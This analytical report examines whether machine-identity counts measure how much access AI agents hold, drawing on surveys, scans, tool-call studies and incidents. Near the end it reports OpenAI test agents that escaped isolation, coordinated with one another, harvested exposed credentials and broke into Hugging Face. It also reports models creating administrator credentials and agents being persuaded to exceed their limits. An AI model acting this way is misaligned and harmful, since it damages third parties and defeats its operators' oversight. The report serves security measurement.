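| Tokens lasting 15 minutes | 3,650,000 | 104 | 2,080 |
| Keys lasting 5 years | 100 | 500 | 500 |

More tokens than keys are issued, but more keys than tokens are live. Once reach is included, the total for tokens is again higher. None of these measures determines how much access AI has, because that depends on which credentials agents use. If a deployment script uses all the tokens and agents use 50 of the keys without supervision, AI access is 50. If agents use the tokens and ordinary scripts use the keys, it is 2,080.

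Short lifetimes limit an agent's access less than a reader might infer from the table. A program that needs a valid token all day has to get a new one every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day, so the 10,000 tokens could have been issued to about 104 programs that are continuously signed in. If the tokens lasted an hour, the company would issue only about 2,500 a day, but those programs would have the same access. An agent keeps its standing access until the company withdraws its right to request new tokens.

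The formula assumes that the company issues credentials at a steady rate and that the number of live credentials has had time to level off. If the company issued all 10,000 tokens at two in the morning, 10,000 would be live for 15 minutes and none for the rest of the day. The number of long-lived keys takes years to level off. A company that starts issuing 100 a year has 100 live keys after one year, 200 after two and 500 after five, although it never issues them any faster. An analyst who saw only the number of live keys might wrongly look for a new cause of the growth, such as AI.

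A scan at a single moment also over-represents long-lived credentials. It would find 604 credentials at this company, 83% of them keys, even though fewer than one in 36,000 of the credentials issued is a key. The ages in Entro's and Datadog's data have this bias. They describe the access that exists on the day of the scan quite well, but not how long a newly issued credential is likely to last.

### Whether any of these measurements identify AI agents

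Weighting the count by privilege and credential lifetime would make it a much better measure of the access that software holds. Measuring AI access would also require identifying which software is an AI agent, which most of these studies don't do.

Like the plain counts, the privilege and age figures from Veza, Microsoft and Entro cover agents and other software together. Sophos counts AI agents as machine identities and asks about the whole group at once. Datadog reports separately on AI and found long-lived keys at nearly half of the organisations that use Google's Gemini models and at 17% of those that use Amazon's Bedrock service. However, these keys are used to access a model, so they don't measure the access that a model holds.

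Tenable comes closest. Besides reporting that 18% of organisations had over-privileged roles that Amazon's AI services could take on, it found that 70% of the roles for agents on Bedrock were inactive, as were 73% of those for SageMaker, Amazon's service for building and training AI models. Counting every Bedrock agent role would therefore have overstated the number in use more than threefold, though an agent could still use the access those inactive roles give. The SageMaker roles are harder to interpret, because a program that trains a model isn't necessarily an agent. Tenable's figures also leave out any agent that runs under an ordinary service account or an employee's login.

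Some researchers have measured privilege by studying the tools that agents use rather than identity records. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) examined the code of 2,562 plugins for the Model Context Protocol and found that 1,438 (56%) used functions for network access and 1,237 (48%) used functions for system resources. The study concerns AI access because developers write these plugins for AI models to use. But it counts a plugin with no users the same as one with a million, and a plugin's code doesn't show which account it will run under. For example, a plugin that reads files can reach every project on a developer's laptop but almost nothing in an empty container.

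*SkillScope* (2026) examined add-on skills for agents, looking for actions beyond what the task requires. Its breakdown by category implies that about 6,600 skills contained such actions. Some skills collected more data than they needed, and a slightly larger number took unnecessary actions. Most of the excess came from the skills' written instructions to the agent rather than their program code. A scan of permissions would miss this excess, because an agent following such instructions uses access its account already has.

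## Studies of AI agents themselves: how they sign in and how many there are

The number of machine identities can track the number of AI agents only if a new agent usually gets a new identity. At many companies, agents often use existing identities instead. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good practice in cloud security, 43% of organisations ran agents under shared service accounts and 31% ran them under a person's identity (Baron, 2026). Counts of the agents themselves vary widely, from an average of 12 per organisation in one survey to more than 500,000 that Microsoft found in its own systems.

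### How companies say their agents sign in

The Alliance surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, which sells software that controls what agents and other programs can access, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. Respondents said how their organisation typically represents an agent's identity when the agent acts. The last column of the table shows how each arrangement affects a count of machine identities.

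| How the agent signs in | Share of organisations | Effect of one more agent on the count |
|---|---|---|
| Application or workload identity | 52% | Adds one or more, unless the agent is part of an application that already has an identity |
| Shared or generic service account | 43% | None |
| Dedicated identity | 36% | Adds one |
| A person's identity | 31% | None |
| Unsure | 12% | Unknown |

The shares add up to 174% because many organisations use several arrangements. If the 12% who were unsure chose nothing else, the rest chose 1.8 answers each on average.

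These are shares of organisations, not of agents. A company with 1,000 agents on dedicated identities and one agent on an employee's login counts once in each of those two rows. The answers therefore cannot establish Baron's conclusion that most agents borrow an identity instead of having a distinct one. Borrowing is still common among organisations. At least 43% have agents that use a shared account or a person's login, and the share could be as high as 74% if no organisation uses both.

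The 36% with dedicated identities is well above the 21.9% that Otsuka and colleagues cite for organisations that treat agents as independent identities. The Alliance's respondents could choose several answers, so the 36% may include companies that have given separate identities to only a few of their agents. The sample was also small. Even if the 228 respondents were a random sample of companies, a result near 50% could be off by about 6 points in either direction by chance.

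Some respondents may have described agents they didn't have. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), which announced the results, reports that 85% of organisations use agents in production. The Alliance seems to have subtracted the 15% who said they don't. But 18% said in answer to another question that they use no agents at all, so the share with agents in production should be at most 82%. Up to 88% still chose a way for agents to sign in. Perhaps the Alliance put that question only to organisations with agents, or some people answered it with their plans in mind.

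The time it takes to set up an identity may partly explain why agents borrow existing ones. Half of the respondents estimated that implementing and maintaining authentication for a typical agent takes at least a day of engineering work, and 7% estimated more than ten days. Baron suggests that people use shared accounts and inherited permissions as shortcuts when proper setup takes this long.

According to the survey, agents work with internal applications or APIs at 56% of organisations, online business applications at 49%, cloud infrastructure at 44%, and laptops and other devices at 34%. A scan that covers only cloud accounts, as Sysdig's did, would miss much of this activity.

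### Whose permissions the agents use

A dedicated identity doesn't necessarily determine what an agent can reach. When the Alliance asked how organisations typically decide an agent's access, only 18% said it depends on the agent's own permissions, although 36% give agents their own identities. 25% rely on predefined rules or automation logic, 23% on the permissions of the person making the request, and 11% on a shared account. The remaining answers were that organisations set no explicit limits (4%) or were unsure (16%).

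Suppose a firm builds a help-desk agent that has its own identity but opens files with the permissions of whoever asks the question. If all 1,000 employees can use the agent, it can reach any file that any of them can open, though only when someone allowed to open that file asks. An attacker who persuaded the agent to ignore that restriction might reach many more files than one person can. The identity's own record might list hardly any permissions, so a security team that weighted it by those permissions would give it a weight close to 0 in the formula for AI access and miss nearly all of what the agent can reach.

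Just over half of respondents said that agents "often" (19%) or "sometimes" (33%) inherit access meant for a person or another system. Another 29% said this rarely or never happens, and 19% did not know.

In total, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, 21% of them strongly. This figure reflects opinion, because nobody compared the agents' permissions with their tasks, whereas *Permissions on the Loose* compared programs' permissions with their code. Many respondents may also have been thinking of other companies' agents, because 57% were moderately or very confident that agents in their own organisation had clearly defined identities and appropriate access. The two shares add up to 131%, so at least 31% of respondents must have held both views. The result also doesn't show that agents have more excess access than other software, which tends to have far too much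 as well.

Companies also find it hard to tell what their agents have done. Only 32% of respondents could distinguish "very clearly" between the actions of agents and those of people. The Alliance used the other 68% in its headline, but that figure includes everyone who chose a weaker answer, and some of them may be able to tell most of the time. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action to its context or to whoever started it. Both results can be true because an employee's name in a log shows who probably started the work, but not whether the employee or an agent did it.

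A company that cannot tell them apart will struggle to estimate c, the extent to which an AI directs each identity. Another Cloud Security Alliance survey (2026), which had 418 respondents and was also conducted in January 2026, provides some rough evidence. Token Security, which sells security software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Only 13% of respondents described their agents as fully autonomous. Most (53%) let agents act alone on low-risk tasks but had a person review riskier actions, and 24% kept a person involved in most tasks.

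By these descriptions, c is between 0 and 1 for most companies' agents, and how far it is below 1 depends on whether the reviews can stop an action. When an agent exceeds its scope, 38% of organisations require a person's approval and 11% block the action automatically. Another 24% require a log entry, which doesn't reduce c because the agent has already acted.

### How often agents' credentials change

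A third of Baron's respondents did not know how often their organisation replaced its agents' credentials. Another 20% said agents got a new credential continuously or for each use, 17% said daily or weekly, 21% said monthly or less often, and 9% said rarely or never.

Frequently replacing credentials inflates the count of those issued to AI agents, as it does for other software. An agent that signs in 50 times a day and needs a new credential each time will use 18,250 in a year, while an agent whose credential never changes will use one.

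Of the respondents who knew the answer, 55% reported replacing agents' credentials at least weekly. Organisations seem to replace machine credentials in general much less often. In the SANS survey, 59% rotated fewer than half of theirs every 90 days. The samples and questions differ, and respondents who know how often their agents' credentials change probably manage them better than average. But if agents tend to have shorter-lived credentials than older software, they will make up a larger share of the credentials issued in a year than of those valid on a given day. A company could then get two very different estimates of how much of its automation is AI, depending on which total it used.

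### Agents missing from the inventory

In Token's survey, 82% of organisations had discovered unknown agents during the previous year, and 41% had done so several times. The Alliance's headline is that 82% "have" unknown agents, which isn't quite the same, because an agent is no longer unknown once a company has discovered it. However, a company that has just found some probably has others.

The Alliance also thinks the finding conflicts with the fact that 68% of respondents were confident they could see their agents. At least half of all respondents must have been confident and also discovered unknown agents. They may be overconfident, but a company with good scanning software would both discover more agents and have better reason to be confident.

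Respondents most often reported finding unknown agents in internal automation and scripts (51% of respondents), followed by AI platforms, including custom tools and plugins (47%), and automation built into online business applications (40%). A script may well have had a service account for years before somebody added an AI model to it. In that case, finding the agent adds one to the inventory of agents but doesn't change the number of machine identities.

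Only 21% of the companies had a formal process for retiring agents they no longer need, and the Alliance warns that many agents keep their permissions and credentials long after anyone uses them. Growth in an inventory may therefore reflect a buildup of old agents as well as the addition of new ones.

Inconsistent definitions are another problem. In Baron's survey, 63% agreed that different teams in their organisation describe AI agents inconsistently. *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security* (2026), a third Cloud Security Alliance survey, sponsored by Oasis Security, asked what counts as an AI identity. Most respondents chose service accounts, API keys or tokens, and chatbots. By that definition, the account for a nightly backup program could be an AI identity. More than 16% of organisations did not track the creation of new AI identities, and fewer than a quarter had formally adopted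 policies for creating or removing them.

A company can also report rapid growth in service accounts because it has brought more of its existing accounts under central management. *Businesses at Work 2026* (Smith, 2026) reports that the number of service accounts managed centrally by customers of Okta, a maker of sign-in software, rose 650% in one year. A company that centrally managed 200 of its 5,000 service accounts, then brought another 1,300 of them under central management, would report the same increase without creating any new accounts.

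### AI tools behind employees' logins

Inventories of agents omit much of the access that agents borrow from people. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), a March 2026 survey, covers 292 executives and 492 office workers, all of whom had used AI at work in the previous three months. Of the workers, 52% had used AI tools without approval. The most common reason, which 80% gave, was that using their own accounts was easier.

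In the previous six months, 16% of the workers had also given an AI tool a password or other login credentials. An agent that can operate a browser could use these to sign in, though a chatbot couldn't necessarily do so. In a company with 1,000 such workers, AI might have 160 logins available without any new machine identities.

In Okta's March survey, 90% of executives were confident that they could see which AI tools their organisation used. But in Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), fewer than half of chief information security officers were confident that they could identify all their agents. Security chiefs may be better informed than other executives, and an agent built into an approved application is harder to notice than the application itself.

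Okta has records of its customers' logins as well as survey answers. Its Enterprise AI Index uses data from more than 20,000 organisations up to June 2026, and places a shift from chatbots to agents in May 2025, when businesses began quickly adopting the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code. Since then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor have each added more business accounts than any established software company in the data.

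Coding agents usually work with the developer's own access, so AI access through people's logins has probably grown quickly since then. The login records can't measure this growth because they show that a developer signed in to a coding tool, but not which repositories or databases the agent then opened. They also leave out personal accounts, which don't use the company's sign-in system, and Okta excluded AI models that companies use through cloud platforms.

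### The scan that found 467% more agents

BeyondTrust, which sells software for managing privileged accounts, scanned its customers' systems and found 466.7% more AI agents than a year earlier. *BeyondTrust warns of 467% rise in enterprise AI agents* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that some organisations had more than 1,000 agents, many of them unknown to security teams.

BeyondTrust (2026) reported a 466.7% increase in the number of agents without giving the starting number, the sample size or a definition of an agent. The number therefore grew to about 5.67 times its starting value, which could mean growth from 3 agents to 17 or from 300,000 to 1.7 million. If the company had more customers in the second year, or its software could by then detect agents in more products, the total would have risen even if no customer had added an agent.

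BeyondTrust attributes the growth to products that include Microsoft Copilot, Azure AI Foundry (Microsoft's platform for building agents), coding assistants, and AI features in Salesforce, ServiceNow, Jira and Confluence. An AI feature that summarises a page in Confluence, where teams write shared documents, may only read what its user can already see. An agent built in Azure AI Foundry might have its own account and permission to change a database. The scan may have counted each as one agent, despite this difference in access.

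BeyondTrust says that agents in many of the environments it studied had privileges comparable to those of human administrators. It doesn't say how many agents or environments this covers, although that number would be a much better measure of AI access than the growth rate is. In earlier research, the company found that creating a long-term key for Amazon's Bedrock service can automatically create a user account with overly broad permissions. Someone who only wanted to send questions to an AI model would then add both a key and an account. A scan that treats every user account as a person would count the new one as a human, which would lower the machine-to-human ratio.

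### What Microsoft's registry counts

Microsoft sells Agent 365, which keeps a registry of a company's agents. In March 2026, Microsoft's *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust* reported that tens of millions of agents had appeared in customers' registries within two months. Microsoft could see more than 500,000 agents in its own systems.

Those agents gave employees a little over 65,000 responses a day, so at least about 435,000 of them, or 87%, gave none on an average day. Most of the agents may still have been in use, because each could have responded three or four times over the 28 days that Microsoft measured, and agents that work in the background may not respond to employees at all. The low activity is consistent with Tenable's finding that 70% of the roles for agents on Amazon's Bedrock service were inactive. Like those roles, idle agents may still hold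 access.

By August, Microsoft was using the registry to find ownerless, unused and duplicate agents, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026). The registry automatically records each agent's owner, intended users, lifecycle stage and the platform it was built on. Microsoft also decides which agents to examine first using their permissions and connections to other systems.

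One agent, Cowork, had 58,000 active users at Microsoft. A simple count of agents includes it once, the same as an agent that one employee built to test an idea and then forgot. If Cowork works with each user's own permissions, it can access whatever those 58,000 people can, which is probably far more than any other agent in the registry can access.

Microsoft (2026) announced in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since its launch in May. It is unclear how much of this is growth, because customers who tried the product before its launch had already listed tens of millions by March. Customers also have to take steps to get some agents into the registry. For example, a company that built agents on Salesforce's or Amazon's platform can connect that platform to Agent 365, which adds all its agents there to the registry at once.

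Since November, these connected agents have also automatically received an identity in Entra, Microsoft's identity service. Microsoft expects to finish extending this to 11 outside platforms, including those of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, in December 2026. An agent that has worked in Salesforce for a year will then receive a new machine identity in its company's records but no new access. The identity could even help the company restrict the agent.

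Microsoft is also removing the need for stored keys in some connections between Agent 365 and other platforms, so the number of identities at a company may rise while the number of keys falls. An analyst who compares a count from mid-2026 with one from 2027 could easily mistake these changes for a surge in AI access.

### Checking the claim of 79 agents per person

These inventories and several surveys can be used to check the average of 79 agents per human identity from Palo Alto Networks' survey of managers. The last column of the table shows how many people would work at each organisation if it had 79 agents per person and each person had one identity.

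| Organisation | AI agents | People at 79 agents each |
|---|---|---|
| Average in Salesforce's survey | 12 | 0.15 |
| Average in Jitterbit's survey | 28 | 0.35 |
| One of BeyondTrust's larger users of agents | 1,000 | 13 |
| Gartner's forecast for a very large company in 2028 | 150,000 | 1,900 |
| Microsoft | 500,000 | 6,300 |

None of these results is plausible. Microsoft cannot have only 6,300 employees if 58,000 people there use one agent, Cowork. Dividing its 500,000 agents by those 58,000 people gives about 9 agents per person, and the true ratio is lower if some employees don't use Cowork. Microsoft makes agents and encourages its staff to build their own, so a typical company is unlikely to have nine times as many per person.

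The survey averages are even harder to reconcile with the claim. Salesforce's *Multi-Agent Adoption to Surge 67% by 2027 as Enterprises Race Toward Agentic* (2026) gives an average of 12 agents per organisation, from a survey of 1,050 respondents. CIO Dive notes that Salesforce's partners in the survey included Vanson Bourne, the firm that also carried out the survey for Palo Alto Networks, which reported an average of 79 agents for each human identity. Jitterbit (2026), which sells software for connecting applications, surveyed companies that already used AI and found an average of 28 agents. Gartner (2026) puts the average for a Fortune Global 500 company, one of the world's largest by revenue, at fewer than 15 agents in 2025 and predicts more than 150,000 by 2028. At a company with 50,000 employees, that would still be only about 3 agents per person.

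Both of Vanson Bourne's averages could be right if Salesforce's respondents counted agent designs and Palo Alto Networks' respondents counted running copies. A firm with 1,000 staff would then need about 6,600 copies of each of its 12 agents. Some companies might briefly run that many when busy, but it would be a strange average. Many managers probably counted things that are not agents. The Alliance's survey with Oasis makes this more plausible, because most of its respondents said that service accounts and API keys were AI identities.

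In ConductorOne's survey of larger US organisations, 95% said that agents were performing IT or security tasks autonomously, but only 47% said that machine identities outnumbered human users. At least 48% therefore reported having agents at work without reporting more machine identities than people. Those organisations could not have had 79 agents per person if each agent counted as a machine identity.

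SailPoint, another seller of identity software, states in *The year of the AI agent* that agents "now outnumber the humans overseeing them". The report draws on a survey of 100 security leaders. The claim does not necessarily imply a high ratio, because the people who oversee agents may be a small team. A company with five administrators and six agents would fit the description. SailPoint also reports that 91% of organisations are deploying or evaluating agents, which includes companies that do not have any yet.

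Surveys about how widely companies use agents are less helpful, because they don't measure how many agents each company has. Okta's *Businesses at Work Report 2026* (2026) says that 82% of organisations describe their use of agents as moderate or limited, which sounds far from 79 per person. Smith explains that these answers come from Okta's *AI at Work 2025* (2025), a survey of about 260 executives in April and May 2025. That was almost a year before the Palo Alto Networks survey. Of those executives, 91% said their organisation used agents, so only about 9% can have described their use as more than moderate.

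In Okta's March 2026 survey, 58% of executives reported widespread use of AI agents and 35% moderate use. Agents had spread quickly by then, but the question's wording may also have raised these figures. It gave Microsoft Copilot and GitHub Copilot as examples of agents, so an executive whose staff all had an office assistant could reasonably answer "widespread". Even one assistant per employee would be only 1/79 of the ratio in question.

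Surveys of the wider economy report much less use of AI. *Fortune*'s *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau figures that put AI use at a quarter of US businesses, rising to more than 60% in computing and publishing. Palo Alto Networks found that 99% of organisations use agents. The results don't directly conflict, because the Census Bureau's survey includes very small businesses, whereas Palo Alto Networks surveyed security managers at companies in 20 countries with revenue of at least $10.1 million.

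Employees' reports also differ from managers'. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they used it daily. If those shares held in a firm with 1,000 staff and 79,000 agents, there would be almost 500 agents for every daily user. This does not prove that the ratio of agents to staff is wrong, because agents can run without anyone talking to them, but somebody still has to set them up and pay for them.

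### If agents grow faster than machine identities

BeyondTrust's increase of 467% is more than ten times the 44% growth in machine identities that Entro found. The two companies studied different customers over different periods, but comparing the rates shows how much depends on the share of identities that agents hold. If s is that share at the start of the year, gₐ is the growth in agents' identities and gₒ is the growth in all others, then the growth in the total is:

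g = s·gₐ + (1 − s)·gₒ

Suppose the total number of identities grew by 44%, the number of agents grew by 467%, and each agent had one identity. If the number of other identities did not grow, agents must have started the year with 9.4% of the total. If it grew by 40%, agents started with 0.9%. They could have started with more than 9.4% only if the number of other identities fell.

In either case, the count would have been a poor guide to AI access. If the average agent identity had as much access at the end of the year as at the start, the access that AI holds through machine identities would have multiplied by 5.67, while the count of machine identities multiplied by 1.44. The average AI access per machine identity would therefore have almost quadrupled, and the count is a good proxy only if that average stays steady. Agents that used shared accounts or employees' logins would have widened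 the gap between AI access and the count.

By contrast, the managers surveyed by Palo Alto Networks expected agents to grow by 85% in a year and all machine identities by 77%. Since agents already made up 72% of the identities in their answers, the two totals would rise almost together, and the average AI access per identity would change by only about 5%. The count would then be an excellent proxy for AI access. But these figures depend on the average of 79 agents per human identity, which doesn't fit any of the inventories.

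The average of 79 agents per human identity also doesn't fit BeyondTrust's growth rate. If agents had multiplied by 5.67 in a year to reach that average, there would have been 14 per human identity a year earlier. CyberArk's ratio of 82 to 1 for that earlier year would then have included 68 ordinary machine identities per human, more than twice the 30 in 2026.

Machine identity counts are a poor proxy for AI access even under slower estimates of agent growth. Jitterbit's respondents expected to go from 28 agents to 40 by the end of the year, a 43% increase that almost matches Entro's 44% for machine identities. But with one identity each, 12 more agents would be a negligible part of the growth in a company with tens of thousands of machine identities, so the two rates could match one year and differ widely the next.

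## Activity logs and incidents

Activity logs record what software did, while permissions and inventories describe what it could do. The logs include actions software took through employees' logins, which a count of machine identities leaves out. They could therefore be a better guide to AI access, if someone can tell which recorded events came from an AI.

### Events recorded under people's names

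DoControl sells software for controlling access to data in online business applications. Its *2026 Non-Human Identities (NHI) Report* (2026) uses customers' event logs from six of these applications to estimate the share of events that came from software instead of a person. An event is one recorded action, such as opening a file, posting a message or syncing a folder. The last column of the table gives the software share as a ratio, for comparison with the ratios of identities.

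| Application | Share of events from software | Software events per human event |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft SharePoint | 70% | 2.3 |
| Microsoft OneDrive | 60% | 1.5 |
| Slack Enterprise | 53% | 1.1 |
| Box | 45% | 0.8 |
| Salesforce | 45% | 0.8 |
| Google Drive | 40% | 0.7 |

DoControl's ratios of software events to human events are far lower than the 17 machine identities per human in Veza's data. The ratios would match if all identities were equally active. They probably differ because most machine identities belong to containers, servers and databases and never sign in to Google Drive or Salesforce. A count made up mostly of such identities is a poor guide to who or what opens a company's documents.

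An employee's name usually appears in the logs even when software acted. In DoControl's example, the log entry is "Jenny edited a document", but a program using Jenny's identity made the edit. DoControl's analysts looked for such cases by checking the internet address, the application, markers of impersonation and patterns of use. This method finds some of the access that software gets through people's logins. When the software is an AI, such access is B in the formula.

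DoControl doesn't give the number of customers or the period it studied. Its 40% figure for Google Drive covers events of every kind, but DoControl uses it as the share of edits in the example about Jenny. Programs that scan or index files read much more than they write, so software may be responsible for a much smaller share of edits.

A program's share of logged events also depends on how often it acts, which may have little to do with what it can reach. Suppose the 1,000 staff of the invented firm each produce 50 events a day in its document store. A search program that opens 33,000 files a day would account for 40% of all events. If the firm set the program to open each file twice a day, its share would rise to 57%, though it could reach no more files than before. An agent that sent the whole customer list to an outside address might add only one or two events.

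### Telling an agent from other software

DoControl's figures combine AI agents with service accounts, bots and other automation. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) argues that agents are hard to separate from other automation because every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that is not an AI. An agent keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands, and so does an administrator's script or a package installer.

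Canale and Soulis tested this on one Windows computer with 12 agents built for the purpose, three other AI programs and nine ordinary workloads, each run five times. Two detection rules that used only behaviour wrongly flagged every twin as an agent. Their own detector, which also checks whether the remote service is a known AI provider, flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most of the runs. However, a single scan had only about a one-in-three chance of catching an agent that worked on and off, and the detector could link some connections to an AI provider for only one to five minutes. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the test was too small to rank detectors, but it suggests that the patterns of use in DoControl's logs can separate software from people more easily than AI from other software.

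### What agents do with their tools

A company that provides AI models receives agents' requests, so it can study agents without having to find them first. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's API. A tool call is a model's request for an action, such as running code or sending a message. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. About 8,000 calls (0.8%) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

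Activity logs provide evidence about c, the extent to which an AI directs an identity, which a count of identities cannot provide. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic also found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users had not stopped supervising it, since they interrupted it in 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for the newer users. So c for a developer's login can change a great deal while the login remains one human identity. In a later study, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

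When Claude Code paused its own work, 12% of the time it did so to request missing credentials, tokens or access. Anthropic doesn't report how often users agreed. When they did, the agent gained access mid-task, and if the user supplied an existing key, the number of identities stayed the same.

Anthropic acknowledges limits to the study. Claude made the classifications, and Anthropic often could not tell whether an action was real or part of a test, or whether a customer's staff reviewed it afterwards. Agents that make many small edits also make up more of the sample than agents that act rarely. For measuring access, the main limit is that tool calls show only the access that agents used, which may be less than they were granted. The 0.8% figure therefore does not measure how many agents could do something irreversible.

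In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for the Model Context Protocol between November 2024 and February 2026. An AI model sorted them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it and "action" tools, which change something outside the model. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the period.

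Counting the tools alone would have given a different impression, because only 36% of published tools were action tools. General-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer, were 14% of the tools but 45% of the downloads. The most powerful tools are a heavily used minority, and a few machine identities similarly hold most of the permissions.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. They record installations, so a developer who sets up the same tool on ten new virtual machines can add ten downloads without the agent calling the tool. They also omit many connectors that people add directly to chatbots. The shift towards action tools still matters for identity counts. If a company replaces an agent's tool for reading customer records with one for changing them, the agent may sign in with the same key. The count then stays the same. If the key already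 allowed changes, the access granted to the agent also stays the same, but the agent now uses more of it.

### The theft of the Drift tokens

In August 2025, thieves obtained OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, a chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thieves used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts over about ten days. According to CyberScoop, Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. heise online's *Data leak through Salesloft* names Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, which all sell security products, among the victims.

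Cloudflare (2025) used Drift to let visitors to its website contact the company. The connection also gave access to the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases, which the thieves copied. In a count of Cloudflare's machine identities, the connection would have been at most one entry, and none if the count covered only accounts that Cloudflare had created. No customer's count could have shown that Salesloft, the company behind Drift, also held tokens for hundreds of other companies. Cloudflare describes the attack as reaching all of them through "a single integration point".

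The incident is limited evidence about AI. Although Drift was an AI product, the thieves decided what to export, and the sources don't suggest that Drift's model played any part. An ordinary contact form with the same token would have exposed the same records. Still, the companies had given an AI product much broader access than it needed to answer visitors' questions, and they could not have learned this from their identity counts.

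Larsen and colleagues believe that the thieves mainly wanted more credentials. The thieves searched the stolen data for passwords and keys to cloud services. Cloudflare searched the data stolen from it and found 104 working or expired API tokens in the text of support cases, where customers can paste them when asking for help. It replaced them all and found no suspicious use. A customer's inventory might well list its Cloudflare token without showing that a chat program's credential could open a support message containing a copy.

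### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to the independent evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them communicated with one another, and about 700 joined the attack.

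OpenAI had let the agents install software packages through an internal service, and METR notes that they had only the minimal permissions needed for this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they then found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials publicly exposed on the internet, and later obtained credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud services and code. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In OpenAI's own systems, the agents gained administrator access to part of the cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets.

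Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before OpenAI announced its involvement, reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The company found no sign that anyone had altered the public models or datasets. Its record of the attack contained more than 17,000 events, which were useful for reconstructing what happened but could not have measured the agents' access in advance.

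A count of machine identities would not have revealed this access either. At OpenAI, the agents might have added tens of thousands of identities, or just one if they shared an account, but the weight would have been close to 0 in both cases. At Hugging Face, the agents had no identities of their own. Hugging Face's count would have included many of the credentials the agents eventually used, but as part of its ordinary automation. Even a perfect calculation of A, the access that AI currently holds, would have given a result close to 0 on the day before the attack.

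OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards and had set them hacking tasks, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what a typical office agent would do. But according to Axios, Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models broke into real systems during testing.

### Delegated access and access within reach

AI access can mean delegated access or access within reach. Delegated access is what someone has given an AI, whether through its own account, a shared account or a person's login. Access within reach is what an AI could gain by using credentials it can find. For example, an AI agent for customer support may have delegated access only to the support cases, but if customers have pasted tokens into those cases, the customers' systems are also within its reach.

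The formula for AI access measures the delegated kind. A similar formula covers the other:

R = Σ pᵢ·rᵢ

R is the access within an agent's reach, rᵢ is again how much identity i can access, and pᵢ is the chance that the agent could obtain and use that identity if it tried. The nightly backup program's account has a c of 0, so it adds nothing to delegated AI access. But if its key is in a file that an agent can read, its p may be close to 1.

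This is a good reply to the objection that identity counts measure only ordinary automation, because an agent that goes beyond its task could use ordinary automation's credentials. Machine identities are especially exposed to such use because a program has to sign in without anyone present, so its credential often has to be stored somewhere, whereas a person can memorise a password and confirm a login on their phone.

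The number of stored credentials matters as well. Suppose that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance, q, of being somewhere a particular agent can find it, and that these chances are independent. If there are N stored credentials, the chance that the agent can find at least one is:

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

The chance that an agent finds at least one credential is about 10% at a company with 1,000 credentials, 63% with 10,000 and 99% with 50,000. Adding credentials therefore makes a small company much more exposed. At a company that already has 50,000, adding more hardly changes this chance, although the agent would probably find more of them.

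One credential can also lead to others, as the Drift thieves hoped and as happened at Hugging Face. If each credential leads to m new ones on average, and m is below 1, finding one gives access to an average of 1/(1 − m) credentials, including the first. When m is 0.45, the total is about 1.8. If the company stored twice as many credentials in the same places, m could rise to 0.9 and the total to 10, so the access a thief could gain could grow much faster than the count.

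Agents may add to this stock of credentials. Canale and Soulis point out that agents leave behind scripts, scheduled tasks and connecting programs that nobody approved, some of which are agents themselves. If these multiply faster than a company removes them, their number grows exponentially. Canale and Soulis argue this rather than measure it, but if they are right, AI could increase ordinary automation, and the credentials within an agent's reach, without anyone delegating more access to an AI.

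Even so, the total number of machine identities is a poor measure of access within reach. In Case 1, the invented firm's count rises by 80%, but R may hardly change. The containers use short-lived credentials and the extra certificates mostly replace expired ones, so neither leaves many new keys for an agent to find. R would change far more if someone pasted an administrator's key into a document that every agent could read. Leaked keys often keep working for years, so old ones can also add to R.

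A company's count also leaves out credentials that belong to others. The 14 exposed credentials belonged to users of Hugging Face, so an inventory of OpenAI's identities would not have included them. An inventory may miss credentials created after it is taken. Axios reports that one of OpenAI's models created a new administrator credential during a separate test.

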